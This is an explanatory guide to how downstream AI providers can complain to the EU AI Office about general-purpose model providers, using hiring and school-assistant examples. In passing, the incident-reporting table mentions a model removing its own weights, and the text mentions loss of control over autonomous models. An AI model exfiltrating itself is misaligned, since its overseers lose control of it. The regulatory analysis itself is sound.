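# Downstream provider complaints and scientific panel alerts under the EU AI Act

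## The duties of model providers and what they must report themselves

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the EU AI Act, sets common rules on artificial intelligence for all member states. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its provisions start to apply in stages. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026, after the standards for high-risk systems were late. One chapter governs the large models that run chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Only the European Commission can enforce that chapter, which it does through its AI Office. The office relies mainly on what model providers report about themselves.

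Under the EU AI Act, companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and a panel of independent experts can issue a formal warning. How much these complaints and warnings add depends on what the AI Office already learns from providers, which in turn depends on the duties the Act places on them.

### Models, systems and the companies between them

The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, adds a rule of thumb from the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. Marcelin (2026),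 in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, names GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. An AI system is what a person uses, which combines a model with the interface, instructions and any other software that make it do a particular job.

Suppose a laboratory trains a large language model and sells access to it online. A software firm connects the model to a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, similar to an example in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026). A hospital buys the program for its personnel department. The laboratory is the model provider because it developed a general-purpose model and placed it on the EU market. The software firm is the downstream provider because it provides a system that integrates a model. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in a professional capacity.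 The job applicants have no role in the chain, although a bad ranking harms them first.

Companies often hold several of these roles at once. A laboratory that puts its own model into its own chatbot is both model provider and downstream provider, and it has placed the model on the market even if it never sells the model separately. A Californian laboratory has the same duties as a French one once its model reaches the EU market. A software firm that trains another company's model further on its own data may also become a model provider, though the European Commission holds that this happens only in exceptional cases. Teichmann still counts the threshold among the Act's larger grey areas. A firm that crosses it takes on a model provider's duties while still relying on that company to meet its own.

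### The systemic-risk class

The heaviest duties apply to a smaller group of providers, those whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The European Commission's examples include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

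Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros, according to a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the European Commission cites. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, so for most models classification starts with the provider's own report. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as test results, the number of users or the model's access to tools. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the criteria. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the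 class.

In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Commission's code for such models assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules. They also warned that the compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust it.

### Articles 53, 54 and 55

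The EU AI Act's *Article 53* applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that want to integrate the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to provide information to companies integrating the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

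Under Article 54, providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before they place a model on the EU market. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, and track, document and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard exists. Those who follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

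These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them, from requests for documents to fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply before 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a public guide to the Act. In July 2025 the chairs of the drafting groups named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as typical of the class. All three were already on the EU market, so the later deadline applies to them.

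### What a provider must report, and when

The reporting duty takes up one sentence of the Act. Under Article 55(1)(c) the provider must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

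- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act sets no deadline in days for model providers to report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The deadline for a first report under its Commitment 9 depends on the type of harm.

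| What the model's involvement led to | First report due, counted from the day the provider learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their removal by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

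A deadline applies even if the provider only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The Code allows delay only in exceptional circumstances. The deadlines depend on the type of harm, and a cyberattack that kills nobody must be reported sooner than a death. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) presents them as a scale of severity, which is not quite right.

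The five-day category also covers more than the Act does. If an outsider copies a model's weights and no one is harmed, the breach is hard to fit under any of the four results in Article 3(49). A company that has signed the Code has promised to report such a breach within five days, but one that has not could plausibly argue that the Act does not require it to report the breach.

The Code requires the first report to give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model concerned and the material that shows its involvement. The report must also include the provider's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguard that failed, can follow later, as can any patterns found by the provider's monitoring. The provider must send an update at least every four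 weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident is resolved once the provider has adopted corrective measures, so in the first instance the provider decides when the reporting ends. It must keep the records for at least five years.

In the hiring example, the hospital's staff might notice in March that the program keeps ranking applicants with foreign names near the bottom. The software firm investigates, traces the pattern to the model and tells the laboratory on 20 April. If the ranking breaches EU equality law and the laboratory has signed the Code, its first report is due by 5 May. The weeks that the hospital and the software firm took do not count toward the laboratory's deadline.

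The Code of Practice requires signatories to look for incidents beyond their own data, in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for downstream providers, users and other third parties to report incidents, either to the provider or directly to the authorities. Signatories meet the second requirement by telling third parties about direct reporting channels "if available". They only have to consider anonymous channels, incident forms and rewards for finding faults, which the Code lists as examples. A provider could therefore meet this requirement with little more than an email address on its website.

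Besides incident reports, signatories must send the AI Office their Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how they manage systemic risk, within five business days of approving it. Before placing a model on the market, they must also submit a Model Report explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. Both documents describe what the company expects, whereas the AI Office learns from incident reports that something has gone wrong. Under Article 55(3) the authorities must treat all of this as confidential, so the software firm and the hospital have no reliable way to find out whether the laboratory has reported their case.

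### Where self-reporting can fail

A provider will report an event to the AI Office only if it notices the event, judges it serious, links it to its own model and is willing to disclose it.

Providers have difficulty noticing incidents because the harm usually happens in another company's product. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models inside the systems they provide or use. For other companies' systems, it lists methods to take into account, such as privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but sets no fixed minimum. Our laboratory sees at most individual applications going in and individual scores coming out. The pattern shows only across hundreds of rankings, which the hospital holds. If the laboratory had released the model's weights for download, it would not see even the individual scores, since the copies would run on other people's machines. According to the Code's recitals,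 information about the run-up to an incident is often dispersed and may have disappeared by the time the provider learns of the incident.

The provider then judges how serious the event is, with little guidance. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives providers some leeway. Draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) published in September 2025 discusses what counts as a serious incident, but only for Article 73, a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. Two compliance departments acting in good faith could therefore disagree about, for example, how much distress makes a harm to mental health "serious".

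Near misses are a related gap. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories must use near misses in their own risk assessments, but they must include one in an incident report only when it may be connected with an incident that did happen. So if an agent nearly shuts down a power station and stops by chance, the two-day deadline does not apply.

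Linking the harm to the model may be the hardest step. Other possible causes include the software firm's instructions and data, perhaps a second model from another company, and a person in the hospital who acted on the ranking. The evidence that would separate these causes is mostly downstream. Teichmann notes that deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the laboratory has no general right to read them. The deadlines also run from the day the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a provider that looks into few cases will seldom face one. The Code does commit signatories to investigate causes and to fund that work in proportion to the incident, but it is difficult for outsiders to judge whether a signatory does enough.

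The provider also has to be willing to report. Under the Code's recitals, a report is no admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this with the notification of data breaches under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, and adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. This doubt seems fair, because a full report has to describe which safeguards failed, and it goes to the authority that can fine the provider for inadequate safeguards. Failing to report is also risky, since it is itself a breach of Article 55, but that risk is only as large as the chance that the AI Office hears of the incident from someone else.

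The AI Office can also monitor providers itself, within limits. According to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission will focus on monitoring adherence to the code for providers that follow an adequate one. The institute concludes that other actors may therefore matter a good deal. In July 2025 the chairs of the drafting groups called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and noted that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. They also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, because existing law left gaps in protection for employees who know what their company has not reported.

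Complaints and alerts both reach the AI Office without the model provider's cooperation. Under Article 89(2), a downstream provider, such as the software firm, can lodge a complaint alleging that the laboratory has broken a rule of the Act, for instance by withholding documentation or failing to report an incident. Under Article 90, the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026, can issue a qualified alert even if the laboratory has kept every rule. The alert warns either that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

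## Deciding whether to complain and through which channel

Before writing a complaint, a company has to know whether it counts as a downstream provider, whether the model provider has broken a rule that already binds it, and which of the AI Office's channels will take the case. Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), a page in an online edition of EU law, reproduces Article 89(2), which gives downstream providers the right to "lodge a complaint alleging an infringement of this Regulation". It does not give this right to deployers, researchers or members of the public.

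### Who is a downstream provider

Article 3(68) (reprinted by Springlex) defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model. The model can be the provider's own and "vertically integrated", or supplied by another entity "based on contractual relations". A company is the provider of a system if it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also covers providers from outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market.

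The software firm in the hiring example clearly meets the definition of a downstream provider. It connects to the laboratory's model through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), it accepted the laboratory's terms when it opened an account, and it sells the ranking program under its own name. The firm should still qualify if it buys access through a cloud company, since the definition does not require a contract with the model's developer.

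The firm's position is weaker before it has built anything. Article 53 entitles companies that intend to integrate a model to information about it, and the European Commission calls these companies downstream providers in its published answers. The definition in Article 3(68), however, refers to a provider that integrates a model. If the laboratory withholds its documentation and the firm builds on a rival's model instead, the firm may have lost its standing to complain about the refusal.

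It is less clear whether a company that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers counts as a downstream provider. It may never have dealt with the developer and has only a licence, and the Act does not specify whether a licence amounts to "contractual relations". One argument that it does is that the definition applies "regardless of whether" the model is the company's own or another's, which suggests that the two situations are there to widen the definition. Many licences also set conditions that the user accepts by downloading, much as in a contract. On the other hand, the definition names only two situations, and a company that copied the weights from a third-party site under a licence that asks nothing in return arguably has no contract with anyone. The AI Office would probably accept the complaint, because the Commission's description of the channel does not mention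 contracts and the right exists to help the office with its monitoring.

The answer matters little for many open models. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not owe downstream companies any documentation, so a complaint could only concern the copyright policy or the summary of training content. This exemption requires a licence that allows free access, use, modification and distribution. Models with restrictive licences are not exempt, and those licences also most resemble contracts. The answer matters most for a freely licensed model with systemic risk, because its provider has every duty in Articles 53 and 55.

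A company that trains a model further on its own data usually remains an ordinary downstream provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it becomes a model provider when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes this figure as an indicative test for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

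A fine-tuner that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it has to use a fallback threshold. For systemic-risk models, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this threshold as a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which is one-sixth of the true threshold in this example. Model providers do not have to include training compute in the documentation they owe downstream companies, so a fine-tuner may have to use the stricter number.

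A company that fine-tunes a model enough to become a model provider can still complain, because Article 3(68) also covers companies that integrate their own models. The original provider keeps its own duties, and the fine-tuner's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. But by complaining, the company alerts the AI Office that it is another model provider to supervise, so it should check its own paperwork first.

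The same caution applies to a company that builds on a model whose developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company becomes the model's provider if it sells its product there anyway. If it then complained about missing documentation, it would be reporting its own breach.

The hospital in the hiring example cannot use Article 89(2), because it only uses the program. If its own IT department had connected the laboratory's model to a ranking tool and put the tool into service under the hospital's name, the hospital would be a downstream provider and could complain under that article.

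A laboratory that runs a chatbot on its own model also meets the definition of a downstream provider, and it might want to complain about a competitor. Article 89(2) does not expressly require the complainant to use the model it complains about. However, on the page for its general complaints tool, the European Commission describes the downstream channel more narrowly, as one for providers whose system contains a model "from another provider". That description excludes a laboratory that uses only its own models. It would cover a software firm that builds on one laboratory's model and complains about another's, although the Commission probably had in mind complaints about a company's own supplier.

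### What counts as an infringement

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, accepts complaints that a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. Article 89(2) has no such limit. It refers to an infringement of "this Regulation" and uses that phrase twice more in listing what a complaint must contain.

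On the broad reading, a downstream provider may complain about any rule of the Act that a model provider has broken. This would include the duty under Article 52 to notify the Commission of a model that reaches the systemic-risk threshold. That duty is among the most important for the largest models, because the Commission may not know about a model at all if the provider does not notify.

The surrounding provisions support the narrow reading. Article 89 belongs to the part of the Act on supervising model providers, and Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models. Most of the duties in that chapter, including all those a downstream provider is likely to notice, are in Articles 53 to 55. The Commission does not explain its choice on the page, but these provisions would be the natural defence.

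Recital 162, which explains the purpose of the right to complain, does not clearly support either reading. It mentions complaints that someone may have broken the rules for providers of general-purpose AI "models and systems". That scope is narrower than the whole Regulation but broader than Articles 53 to 55, because the notification duty is also a rule on model providers and the words "and systems" seem to cover products such as chatbots. In July 2026, the EU's legislators rewrote the AI Office's powers over AI systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, but left Article 89 unchanged, so the ambiguity remains.

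The broad reading fits the text better, at least for the rest of Chapter V. A web page cannot take away a right that a regulation grants, and the Commission accepts that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the AI Office decides which complaints it treats as ineligible, and a small software firm is unlikely to want to litigate over this.

The firm can usually avoid the problem by alleging a breach of the right article. Suppose it learns from a research paper that the laboratory used well over 10^25 operations to train its model, and finds no sign that the laboratory has notified the Commission. The duties in Article 55 apply as soon as a model meets the threshold, unless the Commission later accepts that the model poses no systemic risk. The firm can therefore allege a breach of Article 55, if it has evidence of one, and include the missing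 notification among the facts.

Under Article 55, only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have duties on serious-incident reporting, cybersecurity, evaluations and risk assessment. The Commission's page, however, lists incident reporting and cybersecurity among the duties of "all" providers of general-purpose models, and mentions systemic risk only for evaluations and risk assessment. A complaint that the provider of a model without systemic risk failed to report an incident would therefore allege a breach of a duty that the provider does not have.

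### Dangerous models and harmful events

A model can be dangerous without its provider having broken any rule. If the software firm finds that the laboratory's model gives usable instructions for making a toxin, that alone is not an infringement. The laboratory would have infringed the Act if it skipped the tests that Article 55 requires for systemic-risk models or left a known risk without adequate safeguards. The firm would have to point to signs of either failure, such as a warning it sent the laboratory months earlier that led to no changes.

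A complaint about a harmful event must also concern a breach of the AI Act. The low ranking of applicants with foreign names may breach EU equality law, but the complaint channel does not enforce that law. Under the AI Act, the question is whether the laboratory dealt with the event as Article 55 requires, for example by reporting it if it was a serious incident. The firm cannot see the laboratory's confidential reports, but it can show when it told the laboratory about the event and what answer it received, and say that it suspects a breach.

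If there is no plausible breach, a complaint is the wrong channel, however serious the danger. The appropriate channel is a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

### Models from before August 2025

A complaint can also fail because of the model's age. Older models have a later compliance deadline, so a complaint in late 2026 that OpenAI has not documented o3 properly would allege a breach of duties that OpenAI does not have to meet for that model until August 2027. The downstream firm can keep its evidence and wait. If its product has since moved to a newer model, it should check whether the same fault persists there.

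A version's release date does not always determine which deadline applies. Orrick reports that, under the guidelines, if the original provider develops a model further from the same large pre-training run (the long first phase of training), the result counts as the same model, even if this happens after release. A version from spring 2026 could therefore count as a model from spring 2025, and its provider could argue for the later deadline. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a new version comes from a new pre-training run. A complainant can say what it knows about the model's origin and leave the rest to the AI Office, which can ask the provider.

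Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties already applied to new models, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. It also promised not to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as breaking their commitments if they did not implement everything at once. A complaint about a lapse in that year will be stronger if the lapse has continued since 2 August 2026.

### The three channels compared

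The AI Office runs three channels for reports about breaches of the Act, and only two of them accept reports about models.

| | Downstream provider channel | General complaints tool | Whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Downstream providers | Any person or organisation | Individuals professionally connected to a model provider, or to a provider of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
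| Subject | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by model providers | Breaches by providers or deployers of AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises | Breaches and harmful practices concerning models or AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Anonymity | No | No | Yes |
| What the sender gets back | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible or outside the office's remit | A reference number, a notice if the complaint is outside the remit, and possibly referral to another authority | Confirmation of receipt within 7 working days, a decision on competence within 14, and feedback within 3 months, exceptionally 6 |

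The general complaints tool, which rests on Article 85, is for complaints about AI systems, though it is easy to mistake for a way to complain about models. The Commission expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a comparison by Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka), lists consumers and public interest organisations among the tool's possible users.

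The AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first category has exceptions, including regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure, and systems that banks or police forces provide. Anyone can therefore complain to the AI Office that ChatGPT breaks a rule for AI systems, for example by failing to disclose that users are talking to a machine, but they cannot use the same form to complain that OpenAI has not tested the underlying model.

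The whistleblower tool is broader. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* invites reports of "harmful practices" as well as violations, so an engineer who has seen a dangerous test result can report it without first working out which article the laboratory has broken. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible. It also gives the deadlines in the table, which are much more precise than anything the Commission promises downstream providers.

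The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, interprets eligibility more broadly in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). On its reading, anyone who learned of the practice in a professional context, such as a supplier, may report it. An engineer at the software firm who learned from the laboratory's support staff that nobody had investigated the ranking problem might then qualify. The Commission's own wording requires a professional connection to the provider, and working for a customer may not be enough. AIWI advised the AI Office on the channel's policies, so it is well informed but not neutral. The engineer loses little by trying, since the tool allows anonymous follow-up questions.

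The law also treats the two kinds of sender differently. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act. According to Koivula and Koch's guide for the Future of Life Institute, the directive forbids dismissal, demotion and other retaliation, and the employer has to prove that its action had nothing to do with the report. Protection requires a professional relationship governed by EU law, and it may vary in practice because member states have not all implemented the directive equally well.

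Article 89(2) contains no comparable protection for a company that complains about its supplier. The complaint carries the complainant's name, and the trade news site PPC Land reports, based on the channel's privacy statement, that the Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing the case. The model provider can get access to the file to defend itself. The Commission may also pass information to national authorities where the law permits, whereas the general tool requires the sender's consent for a referral. A firm whose only product depends on one model might therefore reasonably decide not to complain, even with a strong case.

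### Choosing a route

The choice can be made in this order:

1. If the fault lies in an AI system and not in the duties of the model provider, the complaint falls under Article 85. It goes to the AI Office's general tool if the office alone supervises the system, and otherwise to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with the law.
2. If the fault lies with the model provider and the sender is an individual with a professional connection to it, the whistleblower tool is the best choice. It accepts concerns about harmful practices even where the breach is uncertain.
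3. If the sender is a company, it should establish that it provides an AI system that integrates a model. Without such a system it has no right under Article 89(2).
4. The company should then match the facts to a duty in Articles 53 to 55 and check that the duty already applies to the model. If it does, the downstream channel is open.
5. Anyone still without a channel has no formal way to complain to the AI Office about a model.

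The last group includes the hospital, the rejected applicants, and most academic and independent researchers who test models from outside. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards may know more about the model than any company that builds on it, but none of the three channels is meant for her if she has no professional connection to the provider and no product of her own.

The hospital's best option is to give its rankings to the software firm and ask the firm to complain. It can also write a duty to cooperate into the next contract. The firm may refuse for the same commercial reasons that would keep it from complaining on its own behalf.

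There is also an indirect legal route. Under Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), any person with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act may complain to the relevant national authority. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?* notes that the complainant apparently needs no special interest or proof of damage. The authority cannot itself act against a model provider, but under Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) it may ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's tasks.

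A rejected applicant has to complain about the hiring program and hope that the authority traces the fault to the model and then decides to involve the Commission. The authority is responsible for systems, so a complaint about the model alone gives it little reason to act. The Digital Omnibus also postponed the main duties for the category of high-risk systems that includes hiring tools to 2 December 2027, and until then the authority has few rules to enforce against the program.

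Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must reply within four months to a national authority that suspects a breach by a system the office alone supervises, saying either that it will use its powers or why it will not. Article 88 sets no such deadline for requests about models, so an authority that has a problem with the model inside another company's product cannot count on an answer as it could with a laboratory's chatbot.

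Applicants also have rights against the hospital. According to Steptoe, Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them. The explanation could provide evidence for a complaint, although the right covers only high-risk systems and the hospital may know little about the model.

Researchers can report their findings to the provider, and signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to make such reports easier. Researchers can also publish their findings or write informally to the AI Office. Recital 162 allows the office to investigate on its own initiative, so it may act on information from any source. An informal letter brings no reference number and no right to a reply, so the researcher may never learn whether anyone read it.

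## Writing and filing a downstream provider complaint

A company with the right to complain must next explain its case to the AI Office, which knows nothing about its product or its dealings with the model provider. Article 89(2), in the text on ai-act-law.eu, requires a "duly reasoned" complaint that contains at least:

- (a) the model provider's point of contact;
- (b) the relevant facts, the provisions of the Act concerned, and the company's reason for believing that the provider has infringed them;
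- (c) any other information the company considers relevant, including, where appropriate, information it has gathered on its own initiative.

The outcome of most complaints will depend on point (b), where the company has to explain how the facts show a breach of a duty. Under point (c), the company can use its own tests and logs, so it does not have to rely on documents from the laboratory.

### Filing step by step

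1. The company collects proof of its status, because the European Commission wants an explanation of why it qualifies as a downstream provider. The contract or accepted terms of service, an invoice for use of the model and a page showing the product on sale under the company's name should be enough.
2. It fills in the Commission's template, a download on the channel's page, in any official EU language. According to the channel's privacy statement, as PPC Land reports, the Commission collects the name, email and postal address of the complainant and of the person submitting the complaint, and that person's role. It cannot process a form with a mandatory field left blank.
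3. It attaches evidence such as correspondence, screenshots and logs, which the Commission encourages but does not strictly require. Complainants should leave out other people's personal data unless it is strictly necessary, so the software firm in the hiring example would do better to rerun the ranking with invented applicants than to send real applications.
4. Someone with authority to act for the company signs the form and emails it to the channel's dedicated mailbox.
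5. The company keeps the reference number it receives and quotes it in all later correspondence. The Commission promises to handle every complaint confidentially.

The channel's page does not specify what kind of signature the form needs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equal to a handwritten one, on documents sent to the Commission digitally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026. They concern model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine, so they may not apply to a first complaint, but a qualified signature would meet the requirement if they do.

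Under the same rules, a file does not count as received if the Commission cannot open it, cannot verify the signature or finds malware in it. The Commission must tell the sender and allow time to correct the problem. A company whose tests made a model write malicious code should therefore describe the code in the complaint and offer to send it separately.

### What a downstream company can prove

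*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and those who need evidence from them, including access to the model, training data, internal documentation, logs of real use and computing power. A downstream company is better placed than most outsiders because it can query the model and holds logs that the laboratory may never see, but it has little access to the rest.

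| Duty | What the company can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Almost nothing, since the provider gives it only to the authorities, on request | Whether the documentation exists and is complete |
| Information for companies integrating the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Whether it arrived, its date and version, and whether the provider answers requests | Whether all of it is accurate |
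| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Any policy the provider has published | Whether the provider followed it in training |
| Summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Whether the provider has published one in enough detail | Whether it leaves anything out |
| Model evaluation, Article 55(1)(a) | Published test reports and the results of its own tests | Which tests the provider ran, on which version and with what results |
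| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) | Changes in the model's behaviour and the provider's reply to a warning | The risk assessment and most internal safeguards |
| Serious-incident reporting, Article 55(1)(c) | An incident in its own product and the date it told the provider | Whether the provider reported the incident |
| Cybersecurity, Article 55(1)(d) | Breaches that become public or expose its own data | How the provider protects the model's weights and servers |

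A missing training summary is the easiest breach to prove because anyone, including the AI Office, can check whether one has been published. On 29 August 2026, the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Complaints about those companies would have given the office little new information. It also asked other providers about security and external evaluations, which nobody can assess just by reading a website.

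Withheld documentation is a better subject for a complaint because only the laboratory and its customer know that the customer's request for information went unanswered. The AI Office will probably not find out unless the customer tells it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a form that sorts information by recipient. Signatories must give downstream companies, without waiting for a request, information such as release dates, input and output types, intended uses and the broad origin of the training data. The form reserves details of how the provider trained the model, and why it made its main design choices, for the authorities. None of the items for downstream companies covers refusal rates or safety test results.

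Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at an Italian bank for *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They found that a company building a hiring tool on someone else's model gets only high-level documentation and has little bargaining power to obtain more. They also turned the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into a list of questions. A company could pick out the questions that only the laboratory can answer and send them as its information request. Until the duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, the request should rest mainly on the company's need to understand the model.

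Article 53(1)(b) supports such a request because it requires information that gives downstream companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables them to comply with the Act. A completed form that doesn't do this is not enough. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

Customers cannot see most breaches of Article 55. When a model gives a dangerous answer, the customer cannot tell from the answer whether the laboratory never tested for it or found the weakness and judged the risk acceptable.

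Incident reporting is a partial exception, because the AI Office can check its own files. If the software firm told the laboratory about an incident months earlier and the files contain no report of it, the complaint lets the Office identify a likely breach that the firm could only suspect.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a Finnish company sells a study assistant to secondary schools. The assistant uses a model that the company accesses through an API and that a laboratory placed on the EU market in November 2025. The model is classified as having systemic risk, and the laboratory has signed the Code's transparency chapter.

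The company regularly sends the model the same 500 harmful prompts, such as requests for help with self-harm or weapons. On 1 September 2026 the model refuses 470 of them, or 94%. On 22 September it refuses 305, or 61%. The company has not changed its own instructions or settings, and the laboratory has announced no update.

The refusal rate fell by 33 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points if the prompts are independent of one another. The company may have graded the two sets of answers differently, so it asks two employees to regrade a mixed sample without knowing which run each answer came from, and they reach the same result. The company still cannot tell whether the laboratory weakened a safeguard by mistake or deliberately made the model less cautious.

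On 24 September the company writes to the laboratory's published address for documentation requests. It asks for the current documentation and an explanation of any change in how the model handles harmful requests. The laboratory confirms receipt the same day.

Under the transparency chapter, signatories must update their documentation for new versions of a model. They must also answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days of receiving them, "save for exceptional circumstances". That period ends on 8 October without an answer. The company sends a reminder the next day, hears nothing, and files its complaint on 19 October. The core of the complaint could read:

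> The complainant provides a study assistant for secondary schools and sells it under its own name in Finland. The assistant integrates the laboratory's model under a contract of 3 February 2026 (Annexes 1 and 2). The laboratory's point of contact is the documentation address on its website. Between 1 and 22 September 2026 the model's behaviour changed substantially, but the laboratory announced no update. The complainant's latest documentation is dated November 2025 (Annex 3). On 24 September the complainant asked for current documentation and an explanation of any change in the model's handling of harmful requests. The laboratory confirmed receipt that day but has not replied to the request or to a reminder of 9 October (Annex 4). The complainant considers that the laboratory has infringed Article 53(1)(b). Without the requested information, the complainant does not understand the model's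 current limitations and cannot choose suitable safeguards for pupils. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, the laboratory undertook to answer within 14 days. It has claimed neither exceptional circumstances nor trade secrecy. The complainant attaches its test results as further information under Article 89(2)(c) (Annex 5). Refusals of the same 500 harmful prompts fell from 470 to 305. The complainant does not know whether the laboratory evaluated the change before releasing it.

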